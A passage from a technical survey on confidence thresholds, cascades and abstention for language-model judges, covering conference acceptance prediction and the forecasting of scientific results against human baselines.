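Jung and colleagues combined this procedure with a cascade, in which a cheap model judges every case first and passes on those where its confidence is too low. In their tests, Mistral-7B passed cases to GPT-3.5-turbo, which passed its own uncertain cases to GPT-4-turbo. If GPT-4-turbo's confidence was also below its threshold, the system abstained.

The operator sets a separate threshold for each model, using only the calibration cases that earlier models passed on to it, and gives each model an equal share of $\delta$. If every model is wrong on at most 10% of the verdicts it releases, so is the cascade as a whole. With three models and a $\delta$ of 10%, each threshold must hold with about 97% confidence, which requires at least 33 error-free cases per model.

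The main test used pairs of summaries. The target was 90% accuracy, $\delta$ was 10% and each calibration set had 500 pairs.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, no threshold | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold of .90 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, practical rule | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with upper bounds | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The cascade met the target about as often as its $\delta$ implied, with only 2 percentage points less coverage than the practical rule. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of the guarantee, because the cascade also used two more models. On pairs of chatbot answers, with a target of 85%, the cascade had slightly more coverage than the practical rule with GPT-4-turbo (63.2% versus 60.9%).

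Whether a cascade saves money depends on how it measures confidence. On the chatbot answers, a cascade cost 34% less than sending every pair to GPT-4-turbo when it prompted each model once. Using the five prompts of Simulated Annotators, described in the section on agreement, raised coverage from 60.9% to 63.2% but more than quadrupled the cascade's cost.

The pairs the cascade withheld were also harder for people. When Jung and colleagues collected three to five new human judgements per pair, an average of 81.5% of annotators agreed with the majority on withheld pairs and 90.2% on released ones. The two groups of pairs differed little in the lengths of their answers or the wording the answers shared. So the cascade was at least partly withholding ambiguous pairs, which a stronger model can do little about.

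### Looking up evidence before abstaining

A model may also be uncertain because it lacks a fact, and then a search can help. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a system in which one model, the judge, checks whether another model's short answer to a factual question is correct. If the judge's confidence reaches a first threshold, the system releases the verdict. Otherwise it searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again. It releases the second verdict if the judge's confidence reaches a second threshold, and otherwise abstains.

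They tested small judges on four sets of 2,000 questions, half for calibration and half for testing, with a target error rate of 20%. For Qwen3-8B, one of the judges, coverage rose from 7% to 82% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from 5% to 74% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. But the search made the same judge less certain on 14–29% of the questions, depending on the question set. The second threshold is meant to catch those cases.

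Much of the gain came from the change in prompt rather than the search results. On HotpotQA, asking Qwen3-8B to check its own first verdict raised coverage only from 5% to 7%, which suggests that rechecking alone is not enough. But when the judge got the search prompt with the space for results left empty, coverage still reached 57%. An operator could try that prompt before paying for searches.

The guarantee is also weaker than it looks. Badshah and colleagues searched through all pairs of thresholds and took the one with the highest coverage, and the more pairs they tried, the more likely it was that one would meet the target by luck. A strict correction, which divides $\delta$ by the number of pairs, cut coverage from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA. This correction is too strict because it treats every pair as a separate test, but neighbouring thresholds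 release almost the same cases. Without it, the average error rate over 100 random splits still stayed within the target in every setting, although some splits may have missed it. Setting one threshold at a time, as Jung and colleagues do, avoids the search over pairs.

A web search could show the reviewer whether an earlier paper already reported the same result, but it would help less with a paper on which experts disagree. Searching could also spoil the calibration, because the web may contain the decisions on past papers but not those on new submissions. The reviewer would then be more accurate on the calibration set than in use, and the upper bound would be too low.

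### The price of accuracy differs by task

The coverage an operator gives up for higher accuracy can vary greatly between tasks, even with the same model. In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, Liu, Fan and Fu (2026) tested Jev, the scoring model from earlier sections, which returns a probability for each possible verdict. In the first task in the table, Jev checked proposed answers to multiple-choice exam questions in 23 languages. The other two tasks, comparing pairs of responses and rating single responses from 1 to 5, covered 47 language varieties. Each cell gives the accuracy of the released verdicts, with coverage in brackets.

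| Task | No threshold | .70 | .90 | .95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking answers | 89.57% (100%) | 94.90% (81.73%) | 98.48% (46.95%) | 99.18% (28.00%) |
| Comparing pairs | 74.63% (100%) | 78.66% (82.11%) | 83.97% (53.10%) | 86.69% (38.24%) |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 35.91% (100%) | 46.89% (30.49%) | 62.86% (3.81%) | 69.27% (1.72%) |

A threshold chosen for one task can't be carried over to another, because the same confidence score corresponded to very different accuracy in the three tasks. Verdicts with a confidence between .70 and .95 were right about 93% of the time when Jev checked answers, 72% when it compared pairs and 46% when it gave ratings.

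By these figures, raising the threshold from .70 to .95 withheld about 14 verdicts for every error it removed when Jev checked answers, 3.5 when it compared pairs and 1.8 when it gave ratings. If avoiding one error is worth five human reviews, as in the example for Chow's rule, the stricter threshold is justified for comparisons and ratings but not for checking answers.

Thresholds worked least well for ratings, partly because the probability is spread over five levels, so few ratings reach a high confidence. The confidence score also ranked right ratings above wrong ones only a little better than chance, with an AUC of .60, compared with .68 for comparisons and .84 for checking answers. An operator who only needs to know whether a paper's rating is above a cutoff could instead add up the probabilities of the levels above the cutoff and set a threshold on the total.

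Liu and colleagues also sent roughly the least confident 10% of Jev's cases to GPT-6.1, which cost 31 to 61 times as much per case. Accuracy at checking answers rose from 89.6% to 92.7%, compared with 90.2% when they sent the same number of cases chosen at random. Accuracy at comparing pairs didn't change. GPT-6.1 was better than Jev at checking answers but slightly worse at comparing pairs, so anyone considering a cascade should test it on the task in question before paying for the larger model.

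### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee covers the average over all released verdicts, not each verdict or each group of papers. Suppose a system releases 180 Reject verdicts, of which 168 are right, and 20 Accept verdicts, of which 12 are right. Overall, 90% of the verdicts are right, but only 60% of the Accepts are. An operator can test the Accept and Reject thresholds separately, but each then needs enough calibration cases. Certifying the Accepts at 90% takes at least 22 confident Accept verdicts in the calibration set, and these can be rare at a conference that rejects most papers.

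New cases also have to resemble the calibration set. *SCOPE* (2026), a related method by Badshah and colleagues for comparing pairs of answers, has a guarantee that holds however weak the model is, though a weak model releases fewer verdicts. The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning that they could swap places without changing the statistics. In Kotte's tests, 14 of 16 thresholds missed their target when he moved them to a different dataset. Badshah and colleagues note that a new judge model also requires a new calibration.

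Some targets are out of reach without many abstentions, whatever the method. If a reviewer's error rate is $\mu$ with no threshold and the target $\alpha$ is lower, Kotte shows that the share of cases it must withhold is at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

This is the ceiling on selective accuracy from the first section, solved for coverage. PaperScorer's best version was wrong on 32% of ICLR papers. To get its error rate down to 10%, it would have to withhold its verdicts on at least 24% of the papers, and on more unless its score ranked the verdicts perfectly.

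Kotte tried to certify 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target error rate, with targets of 20% or less. The most successful of his three main bounds certified only 80 of them (11%). A data-extraction task with an error rate of 3% passed without any abstentions, while a set of questions that the models got wrong 80% of the time never passed. The low pass rate is partly due to the bounds, which are looser because they also have to work for answers that earn partial credit. The simplest one needs 150 cases without an error to certify an error rate of at most 10%, compared with 22 for the exact binomial bound.

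A strict threshold can also leave almost nothing to release. With a threshold of 85% on their rescaled score, Terven and colleagues released two of 2,000 trivia answers, both right. When they trained a separate copy of the model to recognise right answers and applied the same threshold to its score, they released 20.9% of the same answers, and 11.3% of those were wrong. The main obstacle was therefore the rescaled score rather than the questions. An operator whose threshold releases almost nothing may do better to improve the confidence score than to lower the threshold.

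## Predicting accept and reject decisions

Konan and colleagues measured how well PaperScorer predicts real accept and reject decisions. Its accuracy depends heavily on the paper. On papers that human reviewers rated in the middle, it does little better than chance.

### Hiding the decision from the model

A model can predict decisions without assessing any research if accepted and rejected papers differ in some incidental way. Konan and colleagues found such differences in several public datasets. In one of them, every accepted paper showed its authors' names, compared with 0.6% of the rejected ones, because the accepted papers were final versions and the rejected ones were anonymous submissions. A model trained on that dataset could predict almost every decision correctly based on whether names appeared.

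They therefore built two collections of their own. The first contains 24,888 ICLR submissions from 2020 to 2026, half accepted and half rejected. They used the latest anonymous version of each paper, which can include changes the authors made in response to reviews. They left out 2024 because only the final versions of that year's accepted papers were available. Even with the names blanked out, those versions had a slightly different layout, which the model that reads page images seemed to detect.

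The second collection has 83,656 arXiv papers and covers NeurIPS, the computer-vision conference CVPR and other machine-learning conferences. arXiv doesn't record rejections, so Konan and colleagues counted a paper as rejected if it used a conference's template but never appeared in its proceedings. Some of these papers may never have been submitted. The accepted papers are versions that authors uploaded after review, so they may include improvements that reviewers asked for. Both problems could make the two groups easier to tell apart than they are at a real conference.

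Konan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, on the papers and their final decisions, without any reviews or ratings. They chose this older model because it probably predates the ICLR 2025 decisions and so could not have memorised them. One test set has about 1,670 ICLR papers from 2025 and 2026, and the other has 1,415 arXiv papers from 2024 to 2026. None were used in training. Both sets are balanced, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

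### Accuracy without a threshold

The AUC in this table is the chance that an accepted paper gets a higher score than a rejected one. Each PaperScorer result comes from a version trained on papers from the same collection.

| System | Input | ICLR accuracy | ICLR AUC | arXiv accuracy | arXiv AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperScorer | images | 68.3% | .736 | 77.5% | .843 |
| PaperScorer | text | 66.0% | .721 | 74.2% | .815 |
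| Gemini 3 Flash | images | 65.6% | .672 | 62.4% | .653 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | images | 65.1% | .690 | 68.5% | .736 |
| GPT-5.5 | images | 63.4% | .692 | 68.3% | .743 |
| Jev | text | 63.4% | .682 | 60.6% | .659 |
| Simple counts | text | 61.1% | – | 62.5% | – |

The image version of PaperScorer beat the best general model on ICLR, Gemini 3 Flash, by 2.7 percentage points, and the best on arXiv, Gemini 3.1 Pro, by 9.0 points. Its ICLR lead over the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro was also small, at 3.8 points on the papers both had judged (95% interval 0.4 to 7.3). Gemini 4, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are newer than the models in the comparison and may have closed the gap.

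GPT-5.5 could have memorised some decisions, because its training data runs to December 2025. When given only a title, it answered that it remembered the decision for 30% of the ICLR 2025 papers and 7% of the ICLR 2026 papers. It predicted the decision correctly for 58% of the ICLR papers it recognised from any of several prompts and 65% of the others, so memory does not seem to have improved its predictions.

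The last row of the table comes from a simple statistical model that uses features such as the length of the paper, the length of its sentences and the number of references to figures. Longer papers are more likely to be accepted. On ICLR, the simple model beats a coin toss by 11 points, and PaperScorer, which reads the whole paper, beats a coin toss by 18.

Balanced test sets also make PaperScorer look better in one respect. On ICLR papers with the natural proportion of acceptances, the image version predicted 65.6% of decisions correctly, fewer than it would have by rejecting every paper.

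Training on more papers made the predictions more accurate, but using a bigger model did not. Expanding the arXiv collection from 24,650 to 83,656 papers raised the image version's accuracy from 71.5% to 77.5%. Versions with 3 billion and 14 billion parameters did about as well as those with 7 billion.

### Page images and presentation

The image version was better than the text version by 2.3 points on ICLR and 3.3 on arXiv, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. Images keep the figures and layout that text extraction discards.

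Konan and colleagues shrank ten pages into a single image to test how much the model relies on reading the text. The untrained base model could read only about 30% of the text in the shrunken pages, compared with 80% at full size. Yet accuracy on ICLR fell only from 68.3% to 66.1%. This suggests that a paper's general look helps predict its acceptance, although the text that stayed legible may explain part of the result.

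A confident verdict may partly reflect how polished a paper looks, but wording seems to matter less at high confidence. Konan and colleagues took 30 accepted papers that PaperScorer's text version had given a 45–50% chance of acceptance, and had a coding agent rewrite sections without changing any results. Some rewrites raised that probability, but the gains levelled off before the papers reached 70%.

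### Results with a threshold

PaperScorer's verdicts are right for 683 of 1,000 ICLR papers. Konan and colleagues report that about 333 of the verdicts clear a 70% confidence threshold and that nearly 80% of those, or about 266, are right. The roughly 667 verdicts withheld therefore include about 417 that are right, or about 62%.

| Test papers | Released | Right if released | Right if withheld |
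|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | about a third | nearly 80% | about 62% |
| arXiv | over half | about 85% | at most about 70% |

Verdicts that meet the confidence threshold are more accurate than those withheld, but the withheld verdicts are still right more often than guesses. For ICLR, using the threshold raises accuracy by about 11 points compared with giving a verdict on every paper, but leaves two-thirds of the papers without one.

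Jev reaches the same 70% confidence threshold on only 6% of ICLR papers and 12% of arXiv papers, so an operator who requires that much confidence gets few verdicts from it. Its confidence is also roughly calibrated, with errors of .05 on ICLR and .02 on arXiv.

These coverage figures are for balanced test sets. At a real conference's acceptance rate, more of the released verdicts would be rejections.

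### Clear and borderline papers

Konan and colleagues ranked the ICLR papers by their average human reviewer rating to see which ones PaperScorer judges well. PaperScorer was most accurate on the lowest- and highest-rated papers, and its confident verdicts were concentrated there. Its accuracy was near chance for papers in the middle and lowest just below the median. An operator who uses the system before human review does not have these ratings, but the acceptance score is a partial substitute because it correlates with them at .48.

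GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did well on the lowest-rated papers and badly on those rated in the middle. Unlike PaperScorer, they did badly on the highest-rated papers as well.

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) found a similar weakness in GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which each reviewed 300 papers from ICLR 2026. The papers were split equally between rejected papers, accepted posters and accepted talks, with similar topics in each group. Talks are reserved for the strongest papers. All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none rated talks clearly higher than posters. The human reviewers did, with median ratings of 6.5 for talks and 5.33 for posters.

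With 100 papers in each group, the study could have missed a small difference. Still, if a model gives an outstanding paper the same rating as an adequate one, a threshold on that rating cannot identify the papers that are safest to accept.

Borderline decisions are hard to predict even from the reviews. Wen (2026), in *Decoupling Scores and Text*, predicted ICLR 2025 decisions from the reviewers' ratings with 91% accuracy. Accepting every paper with an average rating above 5.8 did almost as well. Language models that read the reviews without the ratings reached about 81% at best, partly because reviewers are polite about papers they want to reject. But for papers near the borderline with conflicting ratings, predictions from the ratings were about 50% accurate.

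Wen also looked at rejected papers that models had predicted would be accepted. These papers had an average rating of 5.63, and often one reviewer had rated the paper much lower than the others did. It is mostly impossible to tell from a paper whether it will be assigned such a reviewer or whether the area chair will side with them, so training PaperScorer on more papers and decisions is unlikely to make it confident about many of these cases.

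Wen's percentages come from a set with the natural proportions of accepted and rejected papers, where rejecting every paper would be right 68% of the time. The 91% should therefore be compared with PaperScorer's 65.6% on natural proportions, not its 68.3% on balanced ones.

### Good ranking, lopsided verdicts

General models often rank papers reasonably well but still give poor verdicts. Konan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 inspect each paper as a coding agent, which can freely open the text and page images. Its ratings had an AUC of .711 on ICLR, higher than any other general model's, but it accepted only 27% of the papers, and its accuracy was 61.2%. GPT-5.5, run the same way, accepted 10%, and its accuracy was 55.3%.

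Ranking papers only requires knowing which of two is better, while deciding whether to accept a paper also requires knowing how good it has to be. Suppose a conference accepts five of ten papers, and a model ranks those five above the rest but accepts only the top one. The model's AUC is a perfect 1, but only six of its ten decisions match the conference's.

A rough calculation shows how much the cutoff costs. If the scores of accepted and rejected papers follow bell curves of equal width, the best possible cutoff on a balanced test set gives an accuracy of

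$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For PaperScorer's AUC of .736 this gives 67%, close to the 68.3% it achieved. For the two agents it gives 65% and 62%. By this estimate, Claude lost about 4 points and GPT-5.5 about 7 because they accepted too few papers.

Changing the prompt moves the cutoff without improving the ranking. When Konan and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, to be critical and to reject when unsure, it correctly identified 76% of rejected papers, up from 33%, but only 26% of accepted papers, down from 70%. Accuracy stayed near 51%.

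Setting the cutoff using papers with known decisions works better. Gemini 3 Flash originally accepted almost every paper, but with a tuned cutoff on its ratings it accepted half of the ICLR papers and became the most accurate general model on them. But tuning has limits on a ten-point scale, which may be why GPT-5.5 still accepted 74% of the ICLR papers when it read them as images.

Each model needs its own cutoff because the same rating can be typical of rejected papers for one model and of accepted papers for another. In Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's study, Gemini gave rejected papers a median rating of 6. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each gave rejected papers a median of 4 and accepted papers a median of 6.

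### Two committees, one paper

The disagreement between committees in the NeurIPS experiments from the first section also limits how accurate any forecaster can be. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field* (2023) reports that in 2021 the organisers sent 10% of submissions to two committees, which disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23%). The average acceptance rate was 22.7%, so each committee accepted about 200 papers, with only about 99 accepted by both.

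One committee's decisions correctly predict the other's 77% of the time, but predicting that every paper is rejected would be just as accurate. The decisions are still informative, because a paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, about twice the average. On ICLR papers, with accepted and rejected papers in their natural proportions, PaperScorer's Accept verdicts are right 47% of the time. ICLR accepts 31% of its papers, so an Accept verdict raises a paper's chance by only about half.

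Konan and colleagues used the experiment to estimate the highest accuracy that any system could reach. They assume that each paper has its own chance of acceptance, $p$, and that every committee decides independently with that chance. The average of $p$ is then the acceptance rate, which they put at 26%. Two committees disagree on a paper with probability $2p(1-p)$, which must average 23%. Together these give

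$$\mathbb{E}[p] = .26, \qquad \mathbb{E}[p^2] = .26 - \frac{.23}{2} = .145$$

To get a full distribution from two averages, they chose the beta family, a flexible set of curves between 0 and 1. The curve that fits is Beta(0.39, 1.10), which places many papers near 0 and few near 1.

A perfect forecaster would know every paper's acceptance probability $p$ but not how the committee will decide. It would predict the more likely outcome and be right with probability $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is larger. Its average accuracy would be about 83% over all papers, or 80% on a balanced test set. PaperScorer's 68.3% accuracy on ICLR is about 60% of the way from guessing (50%) to the 80% ceiling.

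### Beating the average with a threshold

The ceiling is an average over papers with very different chances of acceptance, so a reviewer can exceed it by using a threshold to leave out the uncertain ones. The table divides papers according to the fitted distribution.

| Chance of acceptance | Share of papers | Accuracy of a perfect forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 42.6% | 97% |
| Between 10% and 90% | 54.3% | 72% |
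| 90% or more | 3.1% | 95% |

With a threshold of 90%, the perfect forecaster would release verdicts on about 46% of papers, and 97% of those verdicts would be right. Nearly all would be rejections. Many papers have almost no chance with any committee, but very few are certain to get in, so even a much better model could give few confident Accept verdicts.

Under the same distribution, a perfect forecaster with a 70% threshold would release about 71% of its verdicts on balanced data, and 88% of those would be right. At the same threshold, PaperScorer releases about a third of its ICLR verdicts, and nearly 80% of those are right. If the distribution is roughly correct, better systems could release many more verdicts.

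These numbers are only illustrative, because the 26% acceptance rate and the 23% disagreement rate are based on different sets of papers. Over all 882 papers, the acceptance rate was 22.7% and the disagreement rate was 23%. Leaving out the 118 withdrawn papers raises the acceptance rate to about 26% and the disagreement rate to 27%. The next table repeats the calculation with matching figures.

| Papers counted | Acceptance rate | Disagreement | Ceiling | Ceiling on balanced data | Outcomes at least 90% certain |
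|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Konan and colleagues' figures | 26% | 23% | 83% | 80% | 46% |
| All 882 | 22.7% | 23.0% | 83% | 79% | 46% |
| Without withdrawn papers | 26.2% | 26.6% | 81% | 76% | 37% |

The choice of the beta family matters even more. Konan and colleagues' two averages would also fit a conference where 77.5% of papers have an 11% chance of acceptance and the rest have a 78% chance. A perfect forecaster would be right on 86% of that conference's papers, but no outcome would be 90% certain, so a 90% threshold would release nothing. Two committees per paper are too few to tell these possibilities apart. With more committees, the organisers could count how many papers every committee rejects.

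The estimate also comes from one year of one conference. PaperScorer's 77.5% on arXiv is close to the balanced ceiling and above the lowest estimate of that ceiling. This doesn't necessarily mean PaperScorer is nearly perfect on arXiv, because the rejections there are inferred and the accepted papers are later versions.

### ReviewerToo's higher score

The ReviewerToo system (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) was much more accurate than PaperScorer on ICLR papers. It used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to review papers in several roles, such as a theorist and an empiricist. Another instance of the model then checked the reviewers' claims against the paper and combined the reviews into a decision. These decisions were right on 81.8% of 1,963 ICLR 2025 papers, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer.

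This sample was easier to classify. It contains 893 accepted papers, including all 593 that the conference selected for a talk or a spotlight (a distinction just below a talk). Those 593 make up two-thirds of the accepted papers in the sample but only 16% of those at the conference. The rejected group includes 500 papers that authors withdrew and 70 that the organisers turned away without full review. PaperScorer's test set doesn't have this surplus of clear acceptances, so the two accuracies are not comparable. Accuracy on a sample like this can exceed the 80% ceiling because the ceiling assumes an ordinary mix of papers.

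The reviewers' own ratings helped determine whether the conference accepted each paper, so those ratings should agree closely with the decisions. The human figure therefore does not measure how well people can predict a decision from the paper alone.

Used separately, the reviewer roles had the same trouble with cutoffs as other general models. A reviewer told to be critical was right on 53.6% of the papers and one told to be permissive on 46.8%, about what rejecting or accepting every paper would give. The best single role reached 71.9%, and a majority vote of all the roles reached 75.1%. Checking and combining the reviews added almost 7 points over the majority vote. Sahu and colleagues' result suggests that a general model can judge papers better than a single rating shows, but the test would have to be repeated on an ordinary mix of submissions to measure how much better.

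### Acceptance and merit

A PaperScorer verdict of Reject with 90% confidence means the conference would probably reject the paper, not that the paper has a 90% chance of being wrong or unimportant.

Konan and colleagues compared PaperScorer's acceptance score with later citations for 678 papers from ICLR 2025. The correlation was about .25, similar to the .26 for human reviewers' ratings, and it accounts for about 6% of the variation in the papers' citation ranks. An accepted paper had more citations than a rejected one in 64% of random pairs. Acceptance itself may explain part of this link, because it brings a paper to the attention of people who might cite it. Citations are also an imperfect measure of value, particularly so soon after publication, and a paper with a serious error can collect many.

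A model and a human reviewer can also reach the same decision for different reasons. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez compared the weaknesses listed in the reviews and found that models more often complained about missing comparisons with other methods, while people more often raised how much computation a method needs. PaperScorer gives no reasons, so someone who wants to know whether a rejected paper has an error in its proof or only looks unfinished still has to read it.

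## Forecasting experiments and replications

Forecasting experimental results is a cleaner test of whether a confidence score separates good judgements from bad ones than predicting conference decisions, which depend partly on who reviews the paper. So far, the score has been informative on some forecasting tasks and useless on others.

### Choosing the real abstract

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models and neuroscientists could pick the real abstract from each of the 200 pairs in BrainBench. The real abstracts had appeared in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Each was paired with a copy in which an expert had changed the result, for example by turning an increase into a decrease, but left the background and methods alone.

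The models did not write an answer. Instead, the researchers computed each abstract's perplexity, which is higher the less probable a text is according to the model. For a text of $t$ tokens it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

The model's choice is the version with the lower perplexity, and its confidence score is the difference between the two perplexities. For example, if the perplexities are 1.459 and 2.173, the model chooses the first version with a confidence score of .714.

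Fifteen language models averaged 81.4% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. Human accuracy rose to 66.2% when only the fifth of answers with the highest self-rated expertise on the topic were counted. The models, which included Llama 2 and Falcon, are now long out of date.

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues checked the confidence score by sorting each model's 200 choices by confidence and dividing them into 20 groups of ten. For every model, accuracy tended to rise with confidence, and the neuroscientists' own confidence ratings showed the same pattern. The researchers call this good calibration, but it is evidence of discrimination, because a difference in perplexity is not a probability. With ten choices in a group, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so the overall trend is much more reliable than the accuracy of any one group.

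Pairs that were hard for one model tended to be hard for the others, with a correlation in difficulty of .75. The correlation between models and people was only .15. A second opinion from a neuroscientist would therefore probably add more than one from another model, even though the neuroscientist is less accurate.

Users of closed models generally can't apply the method, because computing perplexity requires the probability of every word in a text the model didn't write. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues could compute it only because they had the models' weights.

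### Predicting a result from the set-up

In SciPredict, introduced in the first section, models must predict the result itself. Sehwag and colleagues had experts write its 405 questions, of which 40% are multiple-choice, 32% free-form and 28% numerical. One question describes a tendon-repair experiment in rats and asks by how many points two treatments will differ on a tissue score after eight weeks. Any answer from 4 to 6 counts as right. The models had no web search because they could have used it to find the papers.

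Fifteen models got between 14% and 26% of the questions right, and experts working in their own fields got about 20%. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so most of the differences between models and experts could be due to chance. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, got 36.2% of the multiple-choice questions right, 22.4% of the free-form ones and 12.8% of the numerical ones.

The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and also rated how difficult each question was and how feasible it was to predict the result without running the experiment. None of the three ratings reliably correlated with accuracy. GPT-5.2 was about as accurate as the experts but more confident, with an average rating of 3.6 compared with their 3.0. Qwen3 235B answered 16.6% of the questions correctly, with an average confidence of 4.73. It must therefore have given the top rating to at least 73% of the questions,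 and a confidence threshold can't separate right from wrong answers that have the same rating.

When Sehwag and colleagues gave the models background facts that experts had selected, accuracy rose by about 3 points on average, but the models' confidence stayed roughly the same. Background notes that the models wrote for themselves usually made their answers worse.

As the first section described, the experts were far more accurate on the results they rated as feasible to predict. Their confidence ratings were also informative. One case suggests that they could judge feasibility by recognizing when a close precedent applied. An expert was asked to predict a ratio measured in collisions of gold nuclei. The expert answered 0.4, at the edge of the accepted range of 0.25 to 0.40, and rated the result very feasible to predict because an earlier run of the same experiment had given about 0.4.

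The models, too, were more accurate on the questions that experts rated as feasible. An operator could ask an expert to rate each question and release the model's forecasts only on those rated most feasible. But the expert would have to spend time on every question, which removes much of the reason for using a model. The result still shows that some questions were easier for the models than others, and that the models' own ratings did not identify the easier ones.

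### Forecasting benchmark scores

Stated confidence did better in a test on AI research. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, asked models to forecast a language model's score, from 0 to 100, on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). The forecasting models saw a description of the benchmark and of how the researchers ran it, with names and results removed.

Across 767 published results, GPT-5's forecasts were off by 14.7 points on average, or 14.0 when it could search the literature. A forecaster who always guessed the overall average would have been off by 21.4. The open-weight models did at best slightly better than that, and some did worse. On a subset of 140 results, seven researchers in the field were off by 19.6 points and GPT-5 by 12.3.

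A forecast of a score is rarely exactly right, so Park and colleagues plotted average error, rather than accuracy, against coverage. Each forecast came with a stated confidence. As they raised the confidence threshold, coverage fell and the average error tended to fall too. For the 419 results that were accuracy scores, the average error was 8.7 points at a high threshold.

Some of those results might have leaked to GPT-5. Its built-in web search found the source papers of about 70% of the datasets checked, so Park and colleagues built a search tool that excluded those papers. In September 2025, they ran a second test on 79 results from new papers that search engines had not yet indexed. GPT-5 was again off by 14.0 points on average. The average error was 9.3 points for the 23 forecasts with a stated confidence above 50%, which implies an average of about 16 points for the other 56.

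A threshold of 50% would have kept 29% of the forecasts and cut the average error by a third. Some of this gain may come from easier cases. If every model scores near 95 on a certain kind of benchmark, a confident forecast of 95 will be close, but so will a simple guess based on similar benchmarks.

### Why confidence worked in only some tests

| Test | Type of answer | Confidence score | Did higher confidence go with better answers? |
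|---|---|---|---|
| BrainBench | choice between two texts | difference in perplexity | yes |
| SciPredict | option, sentence or number | stated, 1 to 5 | no |
| Benchmark scores | number | stated | yes, for GPT-5 |

BrainBench and SciPredict differ in several ways, and the form of the question can't fully explain why models score lower on SciPredict. Choosing between two texts is easier than producing an answer, and nearly all the models did worse when Sehwag and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions as free-form ones. But SciPredict is harder even in multiple-choice form. Those questions have three or four options, so guessing would get 25–33% of them right if each has one right option. Gemini 3 Pro scored 36.2%, at most 15% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, while the BrainBench models' 81.4% is 63% of the way.

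That difficulty also makes confidence less useful. If a model gets most of its right answers by luck, no score can identify them in advance. Luck can't be the whole explanation, though, because the experts' feasibility ratings separated the models' better answers from their worse ones.

Another possible cause is how the confidence score was obtained. It was calculated from the models' token probabilities for BrainBench, whereas in SciPredict the models were asked to state it. Sehwag and colleagues chose stated confidence because many providers hide token probabilities, and because the probability of individual words is a poor guide to whether a whole claim is true. Stated confidence can be unreliable, as the section on single answers described. But it doesn't always fail, since GPT-5's stated confidence was informative when it predicted benchmark scores, where the answer is also an open-ended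 number. GPT-5 may have been better informed there, because it had read a lot about language models and could look up similar benchmarks.

The real abstracts might also have been in the BrainBench models' training data. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues ran a statistical test for memorised text, which gave a clear signal for the Gettysburg Address but not for the abstracts. The models did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, although the early papers were more likely to have been in the training data. The researchers also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and the test abstracts, and it still beat the human experts. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the models' performance.

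Researchers know the result when they write an abstract's opening sentences, so the background may hint at it, and this subtler kind of help is harder to exclude. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the changed result, which shows that they used the rest of the abstract. They may have understood the methods, picked up the hints, or both. The descriptions in SciPredict probably contain fewer hints, because reviewers removed questions whose set-up gave away the answer.

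BrainBench and SciPredict differ in both confidence measure and task, so either could explain their different results. Researchers could separate the two effects by asking models to state their confidence on BrainBench, or by turning SciPredict's options into complete abstracts and comparing their perplexities. Until then, BrainBench is not good evidence that a chatbot's stated confidence will work, nor is SciPredict good evidence that token probabilities will fail.

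### Choosing the better research idea

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* tested GPT-4.1 on 1,585 pairs of research ideas. As in BrainBench, the model chose between two options, but here both were real and there was no write-up of the comparison for it to read. At least one idea in each pair appeared after the model's training data ended. Without further training, GPT-4.1 got about 52% of the pairs right. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, and with a tool for searching older papers, it got 77% right.

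The same system beat human experts on 45 pairs about language processing, by 64.4% to 48.9%. The human figure comes from majority votes of five researchers, who each spent about nine minutes per pair. The difference is seven pairs, so the size of the lead is uncertain. The system also got 63.6% right on 35 ideas from projects that had never been online, so leaked results can't explain its performance there.

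To get these percentages, the researchers showed the model each pair of ideas twice, swapping the order the second time, and counted the pair as right only if both answers were right. A model that guesses independently each time would get 25%, and one that guesses once and picks the same idea again would get 50%. Mule and colleagues used the same rule for the test in which their small trained model got 77.1% and GPT-5 got 61.1%.

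The rule counts an answer that changes with the order of the ideas as an error, but an operator could treat it as an abstention. Mule and colleagues' trained models gave the same answer in both orders on more than 85% of the pairs. If their best model, which scored 77.1%, did so on 85% of the pairs, then 91% of its consistent answers were right. If it did so on 95%, the figure is 81%. GPT-5 scored 61.1%, so more than 61.1% of its consistent answers must be right, unless all its answers were consistent. Part of the 16-point gap between the two models may therefore come from GPT-5's answers changing more often with the order of the ideas.

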